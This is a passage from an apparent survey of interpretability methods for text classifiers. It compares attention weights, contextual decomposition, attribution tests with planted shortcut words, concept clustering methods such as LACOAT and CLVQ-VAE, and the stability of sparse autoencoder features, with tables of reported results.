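Perturbed masking doesn't transfer easily to the language models now used for much of this work. Palikhe and colleagues list it and DirectProbe only under models like BERT, which read context on both sides of a word. Most current chatbots use models that read from left to right. In such a model, masking a later word can't change an earlier word's vector, so half of the influence matrix would always be zero.

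Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, offer an alternative that trains no probe and can work on both kinds of model. They train the language model itself for a few steps on a single altered example, such as "A duck quacks" with "duck" replaced by "glam", then check where else "glam" has become more likely. If the change spreads to other sentences about the bird but not to those about ducking a blow, the model probably represents the two meanings separately.

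One of their tests used the ending "-er", which has different functions in "teacher" and "taller". They measured how reliably two words with the same function were rated more similar than two with different functions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table also shows a much simpler method, which compares words by the angle between their hidden vectors.

| Model | Perturbation | Angle, best layer | Angle, last layer | Perturbation, untrained model |
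|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base | 0.867 | 0.868 | 0.764 | 0.514 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.657 | 0.518 |
| ModernBERT large | 0.857 | 0.883 | 0.722 | 0.537 |
| GPT-BERT | 0.737 | 0.908 | 0.727 | 0.537 |

Perturbation finds almost nothing in untrained models, which is an advantage over distributed alignment search, a popular supervised method. Rozner and Shain cite earlier work in which distributed alignment search found apparent structure even in networks with random weights. The largest model they tested has 1.4 billion parameters, so we don't yet know whether perturbation works as well on today's leading models.

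The angles are more relevant to MLWE because they, like K-means, use only the vectors. At the best layer, they beat perturbation on all the models in the table, but Rozner and Shain chose that layer by looking at the results. When they considered only words that the model reads as a single token, perturbation did better than the angles on four of the five models. Similar vectors can therefore reflect a real linguistic distinction without a trained probe, provided the user reads a suitable layer. For RoBERTa large, using the last layer instead of the best one lowers the score from 0.893 to 0.657. MLWE adds up four layers, which may give some protection against a poor choice, but all four come from the end of the network. Zhou and Srikumar found that BERT's vectors separated grammatical and semantic labels best in layers below the highest ones. Running MLWE on the middle layers of the same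 classifier would show whether this also holds for the words that drive its predictions.

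## Controlled tests of attention weights and contribution scores

Besides hidden vectors, many classifiers compute attention weights, which set how much each word's vector counts in the next step. Some methods compute contribution scores by splitting a network's internal numbers into the shares that come from different words. Researchers have tested both under stricter conditions than Ventura and colleagues used for T-EBAnO, sometimes on texts where they knew in advance which words a correct explanation should mark.

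### What attention weights are

An LSTM classifier with attention computes a hidden vector $h_t$ for each word and gives each vector a score. It then converts the scores into weights $\alpha_t$, which are positive and add up to 1. The output depends on the weighted average of the vectors:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha), \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of learned numbers. Colouring each word by its weight gives an explanation that needs no training and no extra runs of the predictor. BERT is less convenient because it computes several sets of weights for every token in every layer, so a user has to choose which to display.

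*Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features*, the 2021 preprint on T-EBAnO, objects that only some networks have attention and that non-experts can find it hard to interpret. A more basic problem is that a large weight on a word may not mean that the word mattered.

### Different weights, same output

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights rank words much as other measures of importance do, and whether different weights produce different outputs. One would expect both if attention explained predictions.

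The first test compared the weights with the effect of deleting each word and with gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. It measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A value of 0.37 means that the two rankings put about two thirds of word pairs in the same order. The ranges in the table cover the two classes in each dataset.

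| Texts | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and deletion, LSTM | Attention and gradients, no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Posts on hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes (diabetes or not) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

The last column is for a simpler network that computes each word's vector without using the other words. Its attention weights agree with the gradients much better, which suggests that mixing information between words is a large part of the problem. In an LSTM, the vector at "movie" also contains information about neighbouring words, so a large weight there doesn't necessarily mean "movie" was important. The same mixing can add irrelevant words to MLWE's groups.

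For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden vectors fixed and changed only the weights. In one example, the classifier gave a negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a large weight on "waste". Shuffling the weights among the words 100 times changed this output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. The search found a set that favoured other words, including "was", and produced the same output.

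The search succeeded on many other texts. The main exception was hospital notes that the network classified as describing diabetes. In these notes, a few words are strong evidence, and moving the weights away from them changed the output.

This can happen because the final score, $\theta \cdot h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t (\theta \cdot h_t)$, is a weighted average of the scores that the individual vectors would get. Suppose the vectors for "what", "a" and "waste" would score −4.0, −4.2 and −4.4. Whatever the weights, the probability of "positive" stays between 0.012 and 0.018. But "what" and "a" may have such low scores only because the LSTM has passed on information from "waste", in which case deleting "waste" would raise their scores. The test therefore shows that the output doesn't depend much on the weights, but it doesn't show that "waste" was unimportant.

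### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but object to the second test. Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights with numbers that the component computing them, which is trained together with the rest of the network, might never produce. They also searched for replacement weights separately for each text. For an average IMDB review, such a search can adjust 179 weights and has to preserve only one output, so its success is unsurprising.

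Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention by training versions in which every word had the same weight. They report F1, a measure of accuracy on one class, with a maximum of 1. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the sports posts. Changing weights that the network hardly needs is a poor test of attention, so they dropped both datasets. Attention mattered more on the diabetes dataset, where F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

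They then trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. This is a fairer test, because a single set of parameters has to work for every text. Finding different attention weights this way was harder than changing them text by text, but it still often succeeded. On IMDB, one such network had an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, although its attention weights were very different.

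To test whether the original weights were still better in some way, Wiegreffe and Pinter used them to guide a simple network that processes each word without context. The table gives the network's F1 score with weights from four sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
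| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights are the best guide on three datasets and nearly tie for best on anaemia. Attention from ordinary training therefore tends to favour words that are informative on their own, which supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that such attention isn't arbitrary.

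However, the last row also supports Jain and Wallace. On IMDB, the LSTM trained to have different attention classifies reviews as well as the original, yet its weights are a worse guide than equal weights. It must get its information about the review through vectors at positions whose own words are not very informative. Anyone who read its attention as a list of important words would be misled, even though every weight came from a properly trained component. Users can't tell from a heatmap whether their own classifier works like this.

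Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they advise caution about treating attention as the one faithful explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful word scores should use attention when other methods exist to produce them. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considers the dispute "unlikely to be resolved soon".

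The dispute weakens the argument that T-EBAnO's explanations are more precise because they use the network's inner knowledge. Attention weights are also inner knowledge, since the network uses them to compute its output, but they can still point to the wrong words. Similarity between hidden vectors is weaker evidence, because the network may never compare those vectors. T-EBAnO's advantage over an attention heatmap is that it deletes the words and measures how the output changes.

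### Splitting an LSTM's state in two

Contextual decomposition, from Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, traces what a chosen phrase contributes at every step of an LSTM's calculation. It changes nothing in the network and trains nothing. It writes each hidden vector and each memory vector as a sum of two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c$$

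The $\beta$ parts come only from the phrase, and the $\gamma$ parts contain everything that involves other words. The class probabilities after the last word $T$ are $\mathrm{softmax}(W\beta_T + W\gamma_T)$, where $W$ is the output layer, so $W\beta_T$ is the phrase's score for each class.

An LSTM makes this split difficult in two places. One is its squeezing functions, such as tanh, because the tanh of a sum isn't the sum of the tanhs. Murdoch and colleagues solve this much as SHAP divides credit, by averaging over the orders in which the parts could be added. For two parts $y_1$ and $y_2$, the share of $y_1$ is

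$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big)$$

If both parts are 1, each gets 0.482, and the shares add up to $\tanh(2) = 0.964$.

The other difficulty is that an LSTM multiplies its gates by other values, and both factors can depend on several words. The method multiplies out the product and sorts the terms. Take the text "not good" and a single number in the memory, where a positive value favours the class "positive". When the LSTM reads "good", it multiplies an input gate by a candidate update. With invented values, and leaving out constants and earlier memory, "good" contributes 0.4 to the gate and 0.5 to the update, while "not" contributes 0.3 and −0.9. The full product is 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.28, which consists of four terms:

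| | Update from "good" (0.5) | Update from "not" (−0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate from "good" (0.4)** | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| **Gate from "not" (0.3)** | 0.15 | −0.27 |

If the chosen phrase is "good", $\beta$ includes only the 0.20, so the word keeps its positive score. If the phrase is "not", $\beta$ includes only the −0.27. If the phrase is "not good", $\beta$ includes all four terms, which total −0.28. Subtracting the two single-word scores from the pair's score leaves −0.28 − 0.20 + 0.27 = −0.21, the sum of the two mixed terms. This is how much "not" and "good" contribute by acting together. It resembles the joint effect from deletion experiments, but it is computed from the model's internal values in a single run on the intact text.

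### The negation tests

Murdoch and colleagues calculated this interaction for negated phrases in film-review sentences. Some negations were positive, such as "isn't a bad film", and others were negative, such as "isn't very interesting". The interactions for the two kinds were clearly separate and among the most extreme of all interactions between words. When they calculated interactions by blanking out words instead, the two kinds overlapped around zero.

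They also looked for phrases whose sentiment differs from that of the surrounding text. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. Four other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. One of them was integrated gradients, which averages a word's gradients along a path from a blank text to the real one.

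In another test, they used longer phrases that made up one to two thirds of a review and had the opposite sentiment to the review as a whole. They measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, simple gradients 0.61, blanking words 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. Integrated gradients labelled 87% of the positive phrases negative.

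These results are good evidence that the method can find a phrase's own sentiment, but weaker evidence that its scores are faithful to the LSTM. The correct answers came from human labels or a simpler classifier, and the LSTM may have treated some phrases differently. A method that scores "favorite" as negative could also be correctly measuring the word's effect in context. If deleting "favorite" makes a complaint less clear, the word did support the negative label there. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) adds that the split is an approximation, with some error in how it divides credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words.

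### Methods tied to one architecture

The T-EBAnO preprint objects that one earlier method for scoring phrases was made for LSTMs and is hard to generalize. The description fits cell decomposition, a predecessor of contextual decomposition that scores each word by the change it makes to the part of the LSTM's memory that remains at the end of the text. The objection also applies to the formulas of contextual decomposition, because they follow an LSTM's gates step by step.

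BERT has no such gates, but the same idea could still apply, because self-attention also multiplies two quantities, the weights and the vectors. Each could be split into a part from the phrase and a remainder, and the terms of their product could be sorted in the same way. The softmax and the other non-linear steps would need their own rules, and errors could build up over the 12 layers. Someone has to do this work for every new kind of network, whereas MLWE only needs a choice of layers and a way to join word pieces. T-EBAnO is therefore easier to adapt, although it has no equivalent of the interaction score.

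In *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) estimate how much information about each input word is present in another word's hidden vector. They add random noise and observe what changes, a method that works for convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers such as BERT. They then cluster neighbouring words whose vectors contain similar information, which produces phrases such as "a good movie". A separate measure links words that are further apart. In one example, "good" began to count as negative in the sixth layer because its vector contained information from "n't".

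This comes closer than MLWE to measuring which words the network combines, but it is so slow that Li and colleagues calculate it in advance for a whole dataset. Their evidence for it comes mainly from case studies.

### Stitched documents and verb agreement

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) designed two tests in which they could predict where the important word should be. For the first, they shuffled sentences from different documents and joined ten at a time. If a network assigns the result to "electronics", the most important word should come from a sentence that was originally in an electronics post. They used Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, as well as posts on 20 topics.

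In the second test, a network reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb will be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above [encourages]", the most important word should be "link", even though "editor" is closer to the verb. The text before the verb is grammatical, so broken sentences can't distort the network's prediction.

Two of the methods they compared pass the class score backwards through the network, dividing it at each step according to how much each input contributed. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score itself, and DeepLIFT divides the difference between that score and the score for a blank text. The third main method, LIMSSE, is a version of LIME that runs the network on 3,000 random extracts of one to six consecutive words and fits a linear surrogate to the outputs. The table shows how often each method's top word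 was in the right place when the network was an LSTM.

| Method | Stitched Yelp reviews | Stitched topic posts | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE (surrogate) | 93% | 83% | 67% |
| LRP | 91% | 79% | 86% |
| DeepLIFT | 94% | 78% | 85% |
| Cell decomposition | 92% | 77% | 86% |
| Size of the gradient | 67% | 25% | 63% |
| Deleting each word | 85% | 54% | 79% |
| Blanking each word's vector | 74% | 60% | 86% |
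| Random word | 70% | 22% | 27% |

On stitched documents, the surrogate had the highest score in most comparisons. The exceptions were both on Yelp reviews, where DeepLIFT narrowly beat it for the LSTM, and two gradient-based methods beat it for the convolutional network. The surrogate failed on verbs, where simply choosing the last word before the verb would have been right 66% of the time. LRP and DeepLIFT did well on both tests.

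The failure on verbs is only weak evidence against surrogates in general. A six-word extract often can't include both the subject and the words around a distant verb, so the samples don't contain the information the surrogate needs. A version of LIME that removed random words from the whole sentence would not have this limit, though it would create more broken text.

The scores for cell decomposition support the objection about architecture. On another set of posts, in which people had marked the relevant words, cell decomposition was right 72% of the time for the LSTM but only 36% for one of the other networks. LRP scored 74% for the LSTM and 72% for the other network. But LRP needed a special rule for LSTMs that treats their gates as fixed weights, so even a widely applicable method may need adjustment.

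Any of the answers that these tests treat as correct could be wrong. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history [are]", the word "few" is a sensible clue to a plural verb even though it isn't the subject. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparison between methods more than the individual percentages.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made the correct answer more certain by planting it in the training data. They added 20% more examples, each containing invented words that determined the label, whatever the rest of the text said. They used three kinds of rule:

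- One invented word gives the label.
- An invented word gives the label only if a second one is also present.
- Two invented words give the label by their order.

For the two-word rules, they also put single invented words into ordinary examples, so that one of these words alone revealed nothing. Classifiers trained on this data labelled at least 99.7% of new planted examples correctly, while classifiers trained without the rules scored 50%, so the first group must have been using the planted words.

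A method's precision is the share of planted words among the one or two words it ranks highest, depending on the rule. The table gives the results for IMDB reviews. Gradient times input multiplies each word's gradient by its vector. LIME used 3,000 altered copies.

| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word plus context | LSTM: order | BERT: one word | BERT: word plus context | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
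| Size of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The size of the gradient was clearly the best method on BERT, although it had been among the worst for most of Poerner and colleagues' networks. On the LSTM, it found a single planted word every time but usually only one word of a pair. Gradient times input, by contrast, did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. A method's good score with one network and one rule therefore did not reliably predict how it would do with others.

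The choice of blank text or replacement token also affected the scores. For integrated gradients, the blank text was zeros for the LSTM and mask tokens for BERT. Using zeros for BERT would have lowered the method's score for a single word from 0.99 to 0.59. LIME usually did better when it replaced words with an "unknown word" token than with BERT's mask token, and deleting words gave the worst results on average. T-EBAnO deletes words, which is another reason to try replacing them instead.

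The test also helps to judge T-EBAnO's speed advantage. For the order rule on BERT, LIME's precision rose from 0.44 with 100 copies to 0.70 with 1,000, but only to 0.71 with 3,000. At the speed Ventura and colleagues measured, 1,000 copies of an IMDB review would take LIME about 61 seconds, compared with 38 for MLWE. With 1,000 copies, LIME might therefore have taken less than twice as long as MLWE with little loss of accuracy, at least for finding a word or two.

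Bastings and colleagues used one trained classifier for each combination and ran each test once, so small differences mean little. Their invented words are also easier to recognize than most real shortcuts. They warn that results may change with the size and design of the network, so the methods should be tested again before anyone uses these rankings to choose one for a large language model.

### Network internals against surrogates

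Reading a network's internals did not consistently beat fitting a surrogate. LRP and DeepLIFT were about 20 points ahead on verb agreement, and on IMDB, gradient size beat LIME by 10 to 25 points on BERT's planted pairs. But LIMSSE was slightly better on most stitched documents, and LIME matched or beat integrated gradients on BERT for all nine combinations of dataset and rule. The best internal method for a particular network can be more precise than a surrogate, but identifying it requires a controlled test. Without one, a surrogate is safer, provided its samples can include all the words that matter together.

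Neither set of tests included T-EBAnO or any other method that clusters hidden vectors, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim that T-EBAnO is more precise. A good way to test this would be to plant a pair of words that contradicts the rest of a review, then measure how often MLWE's best group contains both words and how many unrelated words it adds.

Deleting either word breaks the rule that needs two words together, so a group with only one of them could have as high an nPIR as a group with both. The feature informative score would then be higher for the smaller group, and T-EBAnO would report only one of the two words. Contextual decomposition could show that the words act together, but only if the user already knew which pair to check.

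## Comparisons of plain clustering with trained concept models

T-EBAnO clusters the words of one text, so its explanations can contain only words from that text. If it marks "charm" in a film review, the user can't tell whether BERT treated the word as praise or as part of "fails to charm". The hidden vector for "charm" may well differ between the two cases, and one way to tell them apart is to check which words in other texts have similar vectors. Some researchers therefore cluster the vectors of a whole corpus, and others train a network to find the groups.

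### Clusters from a whole corpus

LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution) is the corpus-wide method of Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*. Their example is the word "trump", which can be a verb, a surname or part of a building's name. The method has five steps:

1. Run the predictor on its training texts and keep the word vectors from one layer. Words that occur fewer than five times are left out, and the others contribute at most 20 randomly chosen occurrences each.
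2. Start with every vector as its own cluster. Repeatedly merge the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters, until 400 remain (600 for toxic comments).
3. For a new text, score the words with integrated gradients and keep the top ones, which together hold half of the total score.
4. Assign the vector of each kept word to a cluster, using a small classifier trained on the vectors from step 2 with their cluster numbers as labels.
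5. Ask ChatGPT what the members of the cluster have in common with the text.

The marker that BERT puts in front of a text counts as a word here, and in the last layer of a sentiment classifier it usually has the highest score. The explanation then consists of five sentences whose markers have similar vectors. In one case, BERT labelled a negative review positive, and the cluster mixed praise such as "manages to charm" with complaints. Yu and colleagues suggest that an expert can take such a mixture as a sign that the prediction may be wrong.

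Step 4 brings back a trained component. It needs no human labels and can't influence the prediction, so it can't create the kind of code that a jointly trained selector can. On BERT's sentiment classifier, it chose the right cluster for 97% of held-out vectors from layer 5 but only 68% from layer 12, which Yu and colleagues use for their main explanations. The right cluster was among its five best guesses 94% of the time, so most of the errors were near misses. Assigning each vector to the nearest cluster average would need no training, and comparing the two methods would show whether the trained component is worth having.

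Four people judged LACOAT's explanations of 50 predictions. A majority found the cluster relevant in 48 cases and helpful for understanding the prediction in 44. ChatGPT's description helped in 17 cases, including only one of the 22 wrong predictions. Yu and colleagues withheld the predicted label from ChatGPT because, given the label, ChatGPT would explain the prediction even when it was wrong.

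### Subtracting a concept

To test faithfulness, Yu and colleagues subtracted the average of the vectors in the most important cluster from the marker's final vector and had the predictor, RoBERTa, classify the result. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Labels changed | Labels changed by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
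| Film reviews | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Sentence pairs (does one follow from the other?) | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The first two results may be less impressive than they look. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95% of the sentiment clusters came almost entirely from sentences of one class, so the method often subtracts the average of many very similar markers from a marker's vector. If the vector is (5, 1) and the cluster average is (5, 0.5), only (0, 0.5) is left for the output layer to use. Accuracies of 56% and 52% are about what one would expect from a classifier with so little information.

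A random vector is a weak control for this, because in hundreds of dimensions it is nearly orthogonal to the marker's vector. A stricter control would subtract the average of another cluster in the same class. If that changed as many labels, the test would show that LACOAT had found the right class, but not the right concept within it.

### Clustering code

*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to models of program code. It replaces hierarchical clustering with K-means, which handles more data, and divides about 310,000 tokens into 350 clusters. Integrated gradients and a trained classifier then link the important tokens of a new program to these clusters, as in LACOAT.

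The method is well suited to code because code symbols are ambiguous. When a model identifies a program's language, integrated gradients may highlight "<", which can be a comparison, a bracket around a type or the start of a block of PHP. The cluster can show which of these uses the vector resembles.

The clusters were fairly stable when Sharma and colleagues edited programs without changing what the programs do. They measured instability as 1 minus the average overlap between clusters before and after the edit, where overlap is the number of shared members divided by the number of members in either cluster. Instability averaged 0.288, but it was about 0.33 for renaming variables and up to 0.47 for reordering statements.

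Three researchers then judged explanations of the language classifier. The marked token was enough to explain the prediction in 24.3% of cases, and the cluster made up for an inadequate token in another 37.0%. Neither explained the remaining 38.7%. The judges also saw the prediction and a language model's description of the cluster, so some of the benefit may have come from the description. Another limitation is that Sharma and colleagues removed very frequent tokens such as "int" and "{" before clustering, although they note that attribution methods tend to mark such syntactic tokens. The trained classifier therefore has to assign these tokens to clusters made from other tokens.

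### A trained codebook against clustering

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests a trained method directly against clustering. The network, CLVQ-VAE, takes word vectors from a lower layer, such as BERT's eighth, adjusts them, and replaces each one with a nearby vector from a list of 400, called a codebook. Each codebook vector counts as a concept. A decoder with six transformer layers then uses the replacement vectors to predict the word vectors in a higher layer, such as the twelfth. The decoder also receives the original lower-layer vectors, so the codebook doesn't have to contain everything needed for the prediction.

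The codebook learns in much the same way as K-means. In the main experiments it starts from K-means averages, and training moves each codebook vector towards the running average of the word vectors assigned to it. Training differs from K-means by adding the adjustment before clustering, which the network learns by predicting the higher layer.

The comparison used LACOAT's hierarchical clustering, also with 400 clusters. Garg and colleagues implemented this baseline themselves, which often puts a baseline at a disadvantage, but two of them, Yu and Sajjad, were also among LACOAT's creators. They also changed LACOAT's test in several ways. One was to remove only the concept's direction from the sentence's vector instead of subtracting the whole average. For a sentence vector $x$ and a concept vector $z$, the result is

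$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot z}{\lVert z \rVert^2}\, z$$

If $x$ is (3, 4) and $z$ points along the first axis, $x'$ is (0, 4), whatever the length of $z$. The concept comes from the word with the highest integrated-gradients score, and all the methods use the same word. A probe trained on the unchanged sentence vectors then classifies the changed ones, and a larger drop in its accuracy counts as better.

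The table gives the probe's accuracy for four predictors. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 are language models that process text from left to right. The last column is for a sparse autoencoder, which is another trained method. For this method, the test removes ten directions instead of one.

| Texts and predictor | Unchanged | Clustering | CLVQ-VAE | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 87.8% | 62.7% | 5.9% | 43.6% |
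| Film reviews, BERT | 82.5% | 77.6% | 53.1% | 46.6% |
| Film reviews, Llama 2 | 90.5% | 77.8% | 78.5% | 90.9% |
| Film reviews, Qwen2.5 | 87.3% | 67.4% | 61.1% | 87.3% |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 91.2% | 56.3% | 61.3% | 91.7% |
| Toxic comments, BERT | 90.0% | 75.8% | 73.7% | 83.4% |
| Toxic comments, Llama 2 | 84.3% | 77.9% | 79.3% | 84.1% |
| Toxic comments, Qwen2.5 | 83.1% | 63.5% | 58.1% | 84.6% |
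| AG News, RoBERTa | 72.8% | 38.8% | 9.9% | 32.8% |
| AG News, BERT | 74.6% | 66.8% | 64.9% | 33.4% |
| AG News, Llama 2 | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.6% | 90.0% |
| AG News, Qwen2.5 | 88.8% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 89.9% |

Training gave a modest advantage over clustering, and the advantage depended on the predictor. CLVQ-VAE did better than clustering in eight of the twelve settings, one of them by less than a tenth of a point. Clustering won all three settings with Llama 2. Among all five methods Garg and colleagues tested, including single-layer versions of the two trained ones, CLVQ-VAE came first five times and clustering three times.

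On film reviews, the probe's accuracy for RoBERTa fell to 5.9% after the direction was removed, whereas a probe with no information about sentiment would be right about half the time by guessing. The probe gave the wrong answer for nearly every review, so reversing its answers would give the right sentiment about 94% of the time. The changed vectors therefore still contained information about sentiment, and removing the direction must have moved nearly all of them to the other class's side. This shows that the direction matters to the probe, but below 50%, a lower accuracy doesn't mean that the method has removed more of the information.

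A control shows that some of the drop in accuracy isn't specific to the concept. On AG News with RoBERTa, removing a codebook vector that belonged to other words reduced accuracy from 72.8% to 28.6%, about 70% of the drop caused by removing the chosen vector. Removing the chosen vector reduced accuracy more than removing other codebook vectors in eight of the nine settings Garg and colleagues checked.

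This test measures how a probe's output changes, whereas LACOAT's original test measured the change in the predictor's output. For BERT and RoBERTa, the probe takes the changed vector directly from layer 8, skipping the remaining four layers. A more direct test would put the changed vector back into the network and record the predictor's own output, like the test Yu and colleagues used on the last layer.

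In a human study, 14 people guessed the label a classifier had predicted for each of 19 film-review sentences from word clouds alone. They matched it 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with clustering. Their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.86 with CLVQ-VAE and 0.59 with clustering. Participants therefore often saw a sentiment in the clustering clouds, but it did not reliably match the one RoBERTa or BERT had predicted. The 24-point difference is between four and five sentences, so a different selection of sentences could change it considerably. The test also favors word clouds that make the label obvious.

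CLVQ-VAE starts from K-means averages, but Garg and colleagues did not test those averages before further training. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether part of CLVQ-VAE's advantage over LACOAT comes from K-means instead of the trained network.

### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering puts each vector in exactly one group, although a word in context can have several relevant properties. In "a dull performance", the vector for "dull" might contain both a negative opinion and the topic of acting. A sparse autoencoder can represent both. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden vector $x$ as a long list of feature values $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them. Training minimizes

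$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector and $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. For BERT's 768 numbers per word, Garg and colleagues used 24,576 features. Other versions keep a fixed number active, often 32. Each feature has its own direction in the space of hidden vectors, and researchers usually ask a language model to describe the feature from the texts that activate it most.

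A simpler choice of features would be the network's neurons, the numbers it already computes. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) surveys methods that study neurons one at a time. A researcher can set a neuron to zero and see how the prediction changes, without training anything. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and some concepts depend on a group of neurons. Testing every possible group is infeasible, so some researchers cluster similar neurons before switching them off, much as T-EBAnO clusters words before deleting them. Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve the problem of neurons that respond to several things by giving each concept its own feature.

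A sparse autoencoder is a fully external resource, because it must be trained on many hidden vectors before it can explain anything. It also shares a weakness with K-means. It is trained mainly to reconstruct the vector, so a large entry that doesn't affect the prediction adds more to the training loss than a small entry that decides it.

### Features that change with the random seed

If sparse autoencoders find the features a network uses, two of them trained on the same network should find roughly the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model, by training two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

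An algorithm then paired the features of one autoencoder with those of the other to maximize their average similarity. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the vector. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Only 42% of the features qualified. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30% did.

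Training more autoencoders helped only a little. With nine different starting points on the small model, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others. Many of these were easy to describe. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its closest match responded to something else. A single autoencoder is therefore likely to miss some good features.

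The result depends on the design. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reported in 2024, from an earlier test with two seeds, that training was robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap when they used an older type of autoencoder that penalizes the size of the feature values, and when they trained for longer, but less as they added features. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the hidden vectors, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

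Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend autoencoders in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across many models, layers and types of autoencoder, they found that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the vectors and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. They also tended to occupy the same region of the space each time, though their individual directions varied.

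This can happen even in two dimensions. Suppose one autoencoder has two features at right angles, and another finds the same pair rotated by 60 degrees. The best pairing gives each feature a similarity of 0.5 to its partner, so neither counts as shared under the 0.7 rule. Yet each pair can describe every point in the same plane, so in this case the information is stable and only the choice of axes has changed.

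This makes the instability less worrying when the goal is to learn what information a layer contains. It helps less when the goal is to explain one prediction by naming a feature, because a different seed could still lead to a different name. Keeping only features that recur across several seeds would be a sensible precaution, though it requires a training run for each seed. Unlike K-means, LACOAT's hierarchical clustering always returns the same clusters for the same vectors, though they may not be the right ones.

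### Features from networks that have learned nothing

A feature can be easy to describe even if the network never learned it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. Given only the description, the same model then judged whether marked words in new examples activated the feature.

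In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, particularly with the larger models. They failed only in a control that gave a word new random numbers each time it appeared. This suggests that much of the score reflects regularities in the text, which random weights preserve.

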